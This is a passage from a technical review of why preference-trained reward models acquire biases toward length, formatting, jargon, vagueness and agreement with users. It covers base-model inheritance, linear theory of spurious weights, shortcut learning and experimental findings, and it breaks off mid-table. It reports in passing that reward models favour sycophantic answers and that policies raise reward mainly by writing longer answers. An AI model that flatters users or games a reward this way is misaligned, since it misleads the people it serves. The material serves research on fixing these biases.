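They also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data. On 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed. With a second dataset, Unified Feedback, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data shrank the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it.

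That figure may not hold for other models. A reward model built from Qwen, Alibaba's language model, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models, built by other developers, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. But those developers had deliberately kept the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They did not test whether training all the weights would remove more of the bias or less.

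### Why the mark stays

The mathematics of coverage may explain the plateau. If the two responses in every comparison are the same along some direction, the gradient along it is zero and training leaves the weight at its initial value. That value is noise if the model was initialized randomly, but in a pretrained model it comes from pretraining. *LEVI* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, makes this point about spurious correlations, which a pretrained model may keep even after fine-tuning on data that contain no trace of them.

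People judging answers about Python or holiday plans rarely compare "love" with "freedom", so preference datasets may cover this direction thinly. This would explain why the gap narrows with more comparisons, since a large enough dataset provides some signal even about a thinly covered direction. This explanation is a guess, because Christian and colleagues did not measure coverage. Adding a few hundred comparisons between answers that differ mainly in agency and communion could test it. If thin coverage is the reason, the gap should close much sooner than with 100,000 ordinary comparisons.

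Standard training replaces the final layer with a new linear head, so the inheritance is probably not in that layer. More likely, the head learns to reward a broad direction such as "good answer", and this direction lies closer to agency words in one network's representation than in the other's. Christian and colleagues say that establishing the mechanism will take other tools.

One test for a shortage of data compares weights across several training runs. Leanings inherited from pretraining weaken this test, because runs that start from the same language model may all err in the same direction, and their agreement would look like a consistent preference among annotators. Repeating the training from a different base model would distinguish an inherited leaning from a real preference.

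### Against human rankings

A difference between two reward models doesn't show which is closer to people's values, so in 2025 Christian and colleagues compared the models with human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items drawn from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users over about 7,500 items. The ten reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

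The reward models agreed moderately with the human ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29, which means that a model and the human ranking ordered a random pair of items the same way about 64% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. Human raters put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. The models also ranked "Sex" and "Black people" thousands of places lower than people did. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is responsible, because identity terms often occur in responses annotators reject.

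The models also tended to score common words higher. After adjusting for how positive a word is, this held in five of the ten models for the question about the greatest thing, and in eight for the question about the worst. Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer common words for either question, so this tendency also seems to come from pretraining, in which common words are more probable.

These results do not measure how many human values the reward models missed. EloEverything's visitors are volunteers, not a representative sample. They also see pictures, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" can be interpreted in many ways. Some items had appeared in only six comparisons. The reward models learned to judge whole responses to requests, so a one-word answer is an unusual input for them. The evidence for longer answers is encouraging but limited. A search for high-scoring sequences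 of several tokens found similar themes, but Christian and colleagues did not repeat the human comparison on full responses.

The 2025 study also gives a reason not to overstate the base model's role. On its own, sharing a base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. It explained little more of that variation once the analysis included how close the two models were on a standard leaderboard.

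### Probing before training

All of this evidence comes from finished reward models. The obvious way to test a language model before reward training is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a feature in the model's representation. If a probe can easily detect honesty, perhaps a reward model will learn honesty easily too.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main objection to relying on a probe's accuracy, which is that the probe may find information the network never uses. A better measure is how easily the probe learns the feature. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measures this with *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the representations. If a probe becomes accurate after a few examples, the description is short and the feature is considered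 highly *extractable*.

Lovering and colleagues then tested whether extractability predicts what a classifier learns. Each training set had a target feature that determined the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. They varied how often the spurious feature occurred without the target, since those examples show that it doesn't determine the label. In a synthetic task with 200,000 sequences of numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as extractable, the classifier stopped relying on the spurious feature after training on 200 examples where it occurred alone. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which required more than a thousand times as many bits, the classifier still made errors even when a large share of the examples showed the spurious feature alone.

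They found the same relationship in pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The harder the target feature was to extract compared with the spurious feature, the more counterexamples the model needed. In preference data, the counterexamples would be comparisons in which the honest answer is also the shorter one.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text otherwise. For the most extractable target, the policy ignored the spurious feature without any counterexamples in training. For three progressively harder targets, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50%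 of the training prompts. This setup is close to reward modelling but differs in that the reward was fixed and the experiment tested what the policy learned.

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) shows that as few as three probing results can predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, with 40% to 80% less error than a control. But a prediction of overall performance is not enough to determine which values a reward model learns.

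Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for reward models, in which researchers would probe the base model, state a ranking of values, and only then do the reward training. Christian and colleagues came closest when they found that word probabilities in Gemma and Llama match the later difference between the reward models built on them. But they looked at the reward models first and traced the difference back to the base models, so their result counts as an accommodation.

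The test would take few resources by the standards of the field. Researchers could probe several base models for honesty, length and agreement with the user, then train a reward model from each on the same comparisons. The extractability hypothesis predicts that the base models with the most extractable honesty, relative to length and agreement, will need the fewest counterexamples to learn it. The hard part is building the honesty probe. If its training examples let it succeed by detecting something else, such as a confident tone, honesty will seem easy to extract when only that other feature is.

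## Why weight goes to the easier of two correlated features

If honest answers are usually also longer, a vote for the honest answer is usually a vote for the longer one too, and training has to divide the credit between the two features. It can do this badly even with unlimited comparisons, where there is no sampling error. Moya and colleagues derive how training divides the credit in the linear setting, where the network's features are fixed.

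### The first step and the final weights

Let z be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(βθ·z). In direct preference optimisation, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, not a measure of annotators' attention. For an ordinary reward model, β is 1.

Each comparison pushes θ along z with strength β(1 − σ(βθ·z)). At the start θ is zero, so every comparison has equal strength and the first step follows the average difference, μ. If preferred responses are longer on average, length gains weight on that step, regardless of why they are longer.

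Comparisons that the model already gets right then push less. While the score gaps are small, σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4, and the average push is

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ,

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ. Training settles where the two terms cancel, which gives

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Suppose there are only two features, honesty and length, and each has an average squared difference of 1. Let s be the average product of the two differences, which measures how strongly they vary together. With β = 1, the final weight on length is

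2(μ_L − sμ_H)/(1 − s²).

The part with μ_L is the *mean bias*, which arises because preferred responses are longer on average. The part with sμ_H is the *correlation leakage*, which arises because length is correlated with honesty.

| Case | μ_H | μ_L | s | Weight on honesty | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
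| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight that flows from causal features into spurious ones. Leakage can even give a spurious feature negative weight. In the second row, honest answers tend to be longer, but preferred answers are not longer than rejected ones, so the model penalizes length.

### When the two effects cancel

The third row is an example of the exception described earlier, and the two effects cancel exactly. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 0.4 on honesty and none on length, and training recovers those weights. Preferred answers are longer on average, but only by as much as their honesty explains.

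This creates a difficulty for Moya and colleagues' main theorem. Under the theorem, mean bias or correlation "generically" leads to a nonzero spurious weight, meaning for almost all combinations of μ and Σ. But the paper also assumes *invariance*, meaning that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed leaves people's preferences unchanged. If annotators also follow the Bradley–Terry model, and φ contains the features they respond to, μ and Σ are among the theorem's exceptions. So a lasting spurious weight requires some other assumption to fail.

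The small-gap approximation does not explain why weight goes to the easier feature. Suppose that in half of the comparisons, one answer is better by 1 on honesty and the two are equally long. In the other half, one answer is better by 4 on honesty and longer by 1. Annotators who give honesty a weight of 1 choose the better answer 73% of the time in the first half and 98% in the second. The approximation gives length a weight of −1.8 because gaps of 4 are far too large for it. But real training minimises the exact loss, and weights of 1 on honesty and 0 on length reproduce both percentages exactly.

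The label model matters. Suppose the annotators in this example notice which answer is more honest but not by how much, and choose it 73% of the time in both halves. They still ignore length, so invariance holds. But the best fit now gives honesty a weight of 1 and length a weight of −3, since 4 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 1. The negative weight on length compensates for the annotators' nonlinear response to honesty. Moya and colleagues say that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry annotators.

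A missing or noisy feature can also shift weight to a correlated one. In the third row of the table, if the network's honesty feature is instead true honesty plus noise of equal variance, the weight on honesty falls from 0.40 to 0.17 and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.11. Length now contains information about true honesty that the network's honesty feature lacks, so using it improves the model's predictions of the votes.

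The theorem is therefore best read as the claim that, with unlimited data, a spurious feature keeps some weight if it helps predict annotators' choices beyond what the network's causal features can predict. This condition holds in the two cases above and when annotators respond to the feature directly.

### What the simulations show

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of simulated data, each with five causal and five spurious features. In the first, they chose μ and Σ freely, and the trained weights approached the formula's. In the second, and only there, the simulated annotators responded to the causal features alone while the spurious features were correlated with them. The spurious weights rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. In the third, the annotators cared about the spurious features directly.

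The paper attributes this to score gaps that had grown too large for the approximation, but unfinished training may also have contributed. The two-feature example behaves the same way. Length's weight starts and ends at zero but peaks at 0.08, when honesty's weight is 0.25. If s is 0.9 instead of 0.5, length's weight peaks at 0.16, when honesty's is 0.22, and it takes about 14 times as long to fall to 0.02 as to reach its peak. If training stops early, a reward model can keep a weight on length that further training would have removed.

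Their test with a neural network fits the case of blurred features. A hidden quality score determined the preferences. Ten causal features each measured quality with a noise level of 1.0, while one shortcut feature had a noise level of 0.15. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. A statistically ideal model would also have relied heavily on the shortcut.

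One of their linear simulations is harder to explain. The labels depended only on causal features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. The calculation above predicts no lasting spurious weight, but accuracy was just below chance after the correlation reversed, even with 50,000 comparisons. The simulation capped the overall size of the weights, which favours spreading weight over correlated features. But even the most extreme result of such a cap, weights proportional to μ, should leave accuracy above chance.

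### A robot that feeds the back of the head

Reward networks can also go wrong when the labels depend only on the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, labelled using the true reward. The models chose the better movement in 93% to 98% of new comparisons. But a robot arm trained on the learned reward reached its target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches an itch, the success rate was 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true reward.

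A third robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. In nearly all the training movements, the spoon approached from the front, where the two quantities agree.

Thin coverage explains why the comparisons barely penalised this mistake, but not why the model learned the signed difference instead of the distance. A likely reason is that the signed difference was already an input, while the network had to compute its absolute value to get the distance. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, and each additional irrelevant input made it worse.

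### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how well it alone predicts the training labels, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. They call the more predictive feature the core feature and the more available one the shortcut.

The researchers built classification datasets from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it 90% of the time or less. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6. The researchers spread both numbers over 100 input coordinates. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a constant, which they call *amplification*. In other experiments, they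 made the core feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so that the trained network had to undo the scrambling.

When features are correlated, relying somewhat on the shortcut can be correct, so the researchers compared each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for the data. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, this classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight. At 78%, the shortcut's optimal weight is almost zero because, as in the third row of the table, its relationship with the label is no stronger than its correlation with the core feature implies. Multiplying a feature by a constant does not change the optimal decisions.

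When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. This bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in image classifiers. A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds relied on the background far more than an optimal classifier would, even though the birds predicted the label 99% of the time. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely on the birds more. Reward-model research usually lacks this comparison with an optimal classifier, so when researchers find that a reward model favours long answers, they usually cannot tell whether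 it favours them more than its training data warrant.

### Learning speed and the neural tangent kernel

A training step on one example also changes a network's outputs on other examples, and the *neural tangent kernel* measures by how much. Each example has a list of numbers that show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each of the network's parameters. The kernel for two examples is the dot product of their lists. In a reward model, we can treat a comparison as the example and the score gap as the output.

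In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes the course of learning predictable. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training examples, and the network learns each pattern independently of the others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) starts from the standard result that, in training with squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time. When one pattern is 99% learned, a pattern with a tenth of its eigenvalue is only 37% learned.

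When score gaps are small, the loss of a linear reward model behaves like a squared error, and the eigenvalues of Σ determine the learning speeds. In the example with s = 0.5, the direction in which honesty and length rise together has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has an eigenvalue of 0.5. The model therefore learns that honest, long answers are good before it learns which of the two features matters.

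Amplification makes this worse. On the original scale, length contributes half as much as honesty to a typical score gap after the first step. If the network represents length on a scale that makes its differences three times as large, length contributes 4.5 times as much as honesty. In a linear model, the final scores are the same in both cases because the final weight on length shrinks to compensate, so availability affects the scores only during training.

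Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to argue that amplification also affects what a nonlinear network finally learns. For a wide network with one hidden layer, they measure how much the learned function depends on each feature. In a linear network, amplification does not affect this measure. With ReLU units, a common kind that outputs zero for negative inputs, the network depends more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. By this rule, a feature with 85% predictivity overtakes one with 90% once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. But the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, and the proof relies on several approximations, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

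One of those approximations is that examples vary little within each class. Lim and colleagues show that such variation matters even in a linear network. They divide the training data into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share a biased attribute. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight along the centre of a cluster is

πm/(v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero, and v the average variance within clusters. Take clusters with shares of 95% and 5%, and let m be 1. If v is 0.25, the network learns the larger cluster's direction four times as fast and gives it a final weight of 0.79, compared with 0.17 for the smaller one. If v is 0.001, the final weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98.

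These are the best weights a linear model can have under squared error, so they aren't an excess in Hermann and colleagues' sense. A rule that covers only 5% of examples can therefore end up with a small weight even when training runs to completion. The same imbalance could arise in preference data if agreeing with the user is right in 95% of comparisons and wrong in 5%.

Lim and colleagues also examined nonlinear networks trained on images. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on backgrounds or on small patches that the researchers had added. In their experiments on real-world data, shortcut labels were less predictive than the correct labels but aligned more closely with the top eigenvectors. That alignment is a numerical measure of availability.

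### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature early can also slow a network's learning of others. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, in which a network trained with the usual classification loss learns some predictive features but not others. Pezeshki and colleagues call this *gradient starvation*. The preference loss has the same form, so a short calculation shows how starvation would work in a reward model.

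Suppose annotators always choose the more honest answer, which is also the longer one except in a share q of comparisons. Before training, each comparison pushes the weight on honesty up with a strength of 0.5. Now suppose the model has learned to use length as well as it can, and nothing else. The longer answer's lead is then log((1 − q)/q). Comparisons in which the honest answer is longer push with a strength of only q, because the model already gets them right. The exceptions push with a strength of 1 − q. The average push towards honesty is therefore

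2q(1 − q).

If q is 20%, this is 0.32, so honesty still gets 64% of the original push. It gets 19% if q is 5%, and only 4% if q is 1%. Half of the remaining push comes from the exceptions, however rare they are, so a few hundred comparisons in which the honest answer is shorter can matter as much as tens of thousands in which it is longer.

Starvation of this kind slows learning but doesn't stop it, as long as there are some exceptions. If q is zero, the comparisons can't separate the two features. Moya and colleagues include such a case in a simulated reward model, where the spurious feature is an exact copy of a causal one. Training that starts with both weights at zero must then give the two features the same weight.

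### Competing parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tests how predictivity and availability interact in harder problems, using parities, the standard example of a hard direction. Each feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available because there are more possible halves (252 for 10 bits and 12,870 for 16). Flipping some of the labels lowers its predictivity. Paren did more than 50,000 training runs with multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers, and small Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

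With a single noiseless feature and 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits. Multilayer perceptrons did better with more data, and learned 22-bit strings from 80,000 examples. Transformers did worse with more data if training stayed at 10,000 steps. When every example was new, they failed on strings longer than 10 bits. Their training accuracy was also low, so they were learning too slowly to fit the data, rather than memorising it. Increasing the training steps in proportion to the data removed most of the problem.

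Paren then tested which of two features the networks would use. One always had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 50% and 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case, although the Transformers had more training steps than before. A preference for available features can therefore disappear with enough data and training.

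In a third experiment, the data contained one perfect feature and five weak features, each right 60% of the time. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. The networks were trained on 8,000 examples for 100,000 steps, ten times as many as in the first experiment. When the weak features had 4 or 6 bits each, both kinds of network struggled to use a perfect feature of 10 bits or more, even though they had learned a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples when it was the only one.

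Easy features seem to crowd out a better one here, but competition does not seem to explain the whole failure. If it did, the easiest weak features, with only 2 bits each, should have done the most harm, yet with them the networks failed only once the perfect feature reached 14 bits. Longer weak features also add more irrelevant bits to search through and more ways to memorise the training set, which may account for much of the failure.

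When every example was new, multilayer perceptrons improved in all these cases, while Transformers often did worse. Across the experiments, Transformers coped better than perceptrons with noisy labels but had more trouble with complicated features. Reward models are Transformers, so they may cope well with inconsistent annotators but tend to miss values that are hard to compute. But Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons. They also started from random weights, whereas a reward model may already have learned the difficult computation during pretraining.

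### Easy to find, but still outcompeted

The theory of hard directions and the theory of competing features can make different predictions about the same value. Suppose honesty has an information exponent of 1 and the network represents it in 1,000 dimensions. The first theory predicts that about 1,000 comparisons are enough to find it. But if honesty has a correlation of 0.95 with length, only about a tenth of its variation is independent of length. Telling the two apart then takes about ten times as many comparisons, and training takes longer because the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue.

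A three-way parity with no easier correlate is very hard to find, but the reward model would ignore the value rather than reward a surface feature in its place. More comparisons of the same kind should eventually help with a hard direction, but they don't help with a blurred honesty feature, because length remains useful for predicting the votes however many there are.

An easy correlate also helps a model learn the harder feature in one theory and hinders it in the other. In the earlier example of a user who is right 80% of the time, learning agreement was a first step towards learning correctness. By the starvation formula, learning agreement leaves 64% of the push towards the correct rule, so the benefit could easily outweigh the loss. If users are right 99% of the time, only 4% remains, and learning is more likely to stop at agreement.

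### What can be measured in advance

Researchers can measure most of these quantities before training the reward model. Once careful judges have scored a sample of comparisons for honesty, researchers can compute honesty's predictivity, its correlation with length, and the share of comparisons in which the honest answer is shorter. Moya and colleagues' remedy adds pairs of equally good answers to the training data, which directly changes some of these quantities.

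Availability is harder to measure, but researchers could estimate it by computing the kernel from the pretrained network for a few thousand comparisons and checking how closely honesty and length each align with its top eigenvectors. Description length from probing gives a second estimate. If the two estimates ranked the features differently, a later training run could show which estimate was the better predictor.

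For a linear reward on fixed features, researchers could go further and calculate the weights at any point in training. Starting from zero, the small-gap approximation with β = 1 gives

θ(t) = 2Σ⁻¹(I − exp(−Σt/4))μ,

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and I is the identity matrix. This predicts how much a model will reward length at the planned stopping point, as well as after unlimited training. The prediction is less reliable when developers train the whole network, because the kernel may then change during training. A newly added linear head causes a further problem if its weights start at random, since the initial kernel for the layers below depends on those weights. Repeating the calculation with several random heads would show whether the predicted order of honesty and length depends on that choice.

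## What experiments find about length, formatting and sycophancy

Many fully trained reward models give high scores to long, formatted or flattering answers. This alone is weak evidence for any of the theories. The model may have learned the preference from annotators' labels. It may instead give these features more weight than the labels justify, which would suggest that the network or the training method is responsible. Or it may have learned these features before better ones, which only measurements during training can show.

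### Two findings from 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues, in which different prompts make a language model write a better and a worse response. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt. "Balanced" means the researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

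| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.72 doesn't show that the reward model gives length too much weight, even though the labels favour the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, because a correlation doesn't measure weight. If a model scored responses in proportion to their length alone, the correlation would be 1 however small the weight was. The WebGPT labels justify a lead of about 0.23 points for the longer answer, and the table doesn't show whether the model's typical lead was larger.

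Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence on each comparison during training, measured as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. They averaged it over every pass through the data except the first. This average was near zero for most comparisons, so the model had learned little about them. Where the model was confident, it scored the longer response higher, even when the shorter one was preferred.

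A model that used only length would produce the same pattern even if it gave length exactly the right weight. The result is therefore good evidence that these models had mostly learned length, but not that they gave it too much weight or learned it first.

Balancing the data by length gave mixed results. On WebGPT, it left the model barely more accurate than chance, so there was almost nothing besides length for the model to learn. On Stack, the model was still 61.9% accurate, and a policy trained with it beat the ordinary policy in 57% of simulated comparisons, with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257.

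The RLCD result is harder to explain. After balancing, preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, so there is no mean bias. If helpful answers also tend to be longer, Moya and colleagues' formula then gives length a negative weight. Yet the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62. Perhaps the model rewards something that longer answers contain more of, which a correlation can't distinguish from rewarding length itself.

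The researchers got better results by adding comparisons to the data in which a rejected answer to the right question beats a preferred answer to a different question. This cut the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, without lowering accuracy. One likely reason is that preferred answers tend to be longer, so many long answers lose in the new comparisons.

Much of the reward that policies gained during reinforcement learning came from writing longer answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

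Early evidence on sycophancy came mainly from human preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also from 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. Part of the preference for agreement was therefore already in the human labels before any model was trained on them.

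### More than the labels justify?

Long answers also tend to have more formatting and detail, so comparing natural answers can't isolate the effect of one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were rewrites, so the effects of rewriting didn't distort the comparison. Each feature had 100 questions, and three people judged each pair. The researchers tested four reward models, built from Gemma and Llama models and trained on the Skywork dataset.

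The reward models scored the answer with the exaggerated feature higher in more than 60% of pairs, and in 89.5% when the feature was structure. Their ranking differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half when the feature was jargon or vagueness. On average, a feature's correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

Two of these measures make the problem look worse than it is. The first is disagreement with the majority, which is high whenever people are divided. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

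The other measure is how often the model prefers the exaggerated answer. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate exactly would score the answer with the list 0.64 points higher. On pairs that differ only in having a list, it would prefer the list every time, because the measure counts only which score is higher. A rate of 89.5% could therefore come from a model that gives lists exactly the right weight, or even too little. Averaging the model's predicted probabilities, σ(r₁ − r₂), would give a fairer comparison with the annotators' rate.

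Counting only the higher score can also inflate the +0.36 correlation but can't change its sign. If people tend to reject responses with a certain feature, a model that has learned their preferences should score those responses lower too.

The reward models may favour jargon more than the judges did because different people labelled the training data. In the training sample, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The judges in the experiment liked jargon less. The models may have learned the annotators' slight preference, which then looks extreme because any positive weight on jargon makes a model choose the answer with jargon in every pair.

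Vagueness doesn't fit this explanation. Its correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, but the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. This is the study's best evidence that reward models can give a feature more weight than the labels justify. The source of the extra weight is unknown, but it could be pretraining, since vague sentences use common words, and Christian and colleagues found that several reward models score common words higher.

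The pairs are not perfectly controlled, either. In the published example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends aerobic activity for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for the added information.

Which theory can explain the bias depends on whether reward models are more biased than their labels. If a model's weight on jargon matches the labels, the bias comes from annotators' attention and default leanings, and a different network trained on the same comparisons should converge on the same weight. Excess weight needs another cause, such as early stopping, a leaning inherited from pretraining, or how easily the network can extract the feature. Measuring the excess would require the weights that best fit the Skywork comparisons, which nobody has computed.

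Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, used a language model to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these edited comparisons. This reduced the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on the benchmark RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. The models had not favoured exaggerated structure or sycophancy more than people did, so lowering the weights on these features made agreement worse. Linear theory predicts this, because every added comparison lowers the average difference μ along the feature, whether or not μ was too high.

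### Comparisons a model has and hasn't seen

Another way to find out what a reward model relies on is to compare its behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on new data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this with two datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons from conversations with 21 language models, and Community Alignment has 137,000, with all responses from a single model. For each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 overlapping subsets, with every comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five.

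They then calculated the average probability that the reward models gave to the human choice when the comparison was in the training data and when it wasn't. The difference measures memorisation. To explain it, they described the responses with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, and added what the datasets record about users and models. A small network used this information to predict 56% of the variation in probability on seen comparisons in PRISM and 63% in Community Alignment. It predicted 52% and 38% on unseen comparisons, and 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation.

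Much of this predictive power came from features other than surface form. In PRISM, the best predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured responses from certain language models on new comparisons and had to memorise the cases where a less popular model's response won. This may be reasonable, because users ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order. More worryingly, in Community Alignment the reward models did much worse on new comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the data were collected.

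The researchers also think the reward models memorised the wrong comparisons. The models gained most from memorisation on comparisons where users had a strong preference, whereas an ideal model would handle these with a general rule and memorise only comparisons where the preference was weak. This may be partly because the researchers added a term for preference strength to the training loss in PRISM, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward model had no direct access to that information.

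Length and compliance with the user's request, by contrast, affected the reward models' scores more on new comparisons than on ones they had already seen. The models did well on new comparisons if the preferred answer was longer or did what the user asked, and had to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. In PRISM, the comparisons that a model got right only after seeing them often had a very brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word.

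This pattern can also appear when the weight on length is correct. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the time and a reward model has learned exactly that. On new comparisons, the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6 if that answer is longer and 0.4 if it is shorter. If memorisation raises both probabilities to 0.9 on training comparisons, the gain is 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Length then matters less on training comparisons, and those where the shorter answer won look heavily memorised.

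It is also somewhat unclear how much length matters in this study. In the full analysis of PRISM, the group of length and complexity features had a large effect, second only to the identity of the writer on new comparisons. But on their own, these features explained almost none of the variation.

### Removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases inside the network. They tested five reward models: an older one built from DeBERTa, a small language model, and four recent ones near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Their correction starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. For length, these are a concise and a wordy correct solution to the same school maths problem. They average the network's final-layer representation h over the wordy solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result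 to length 1. This gives a direction p, and the correction replaces h with

h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p. If the reward is a weighted sum w·h, the correction subtracts α(p·h)(w·p) from the score, where w·p is the weight the reward model gives to the direction p. The same formula therefore works whether the model rewards or penalizes length, and it leaves the score unchanged if the model does neither.

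To measure length bias, the researchers had each reward model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution averaged 171 words in concise form and 477 in wordy form, while the incorrect one averaged 184. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer and measured how far accuracy fell. The table gives the changes in percentage points, before and after the correction.

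| Reward model | Effect of wordiness on accuracy | After correction | Accuracy lost to hedging | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
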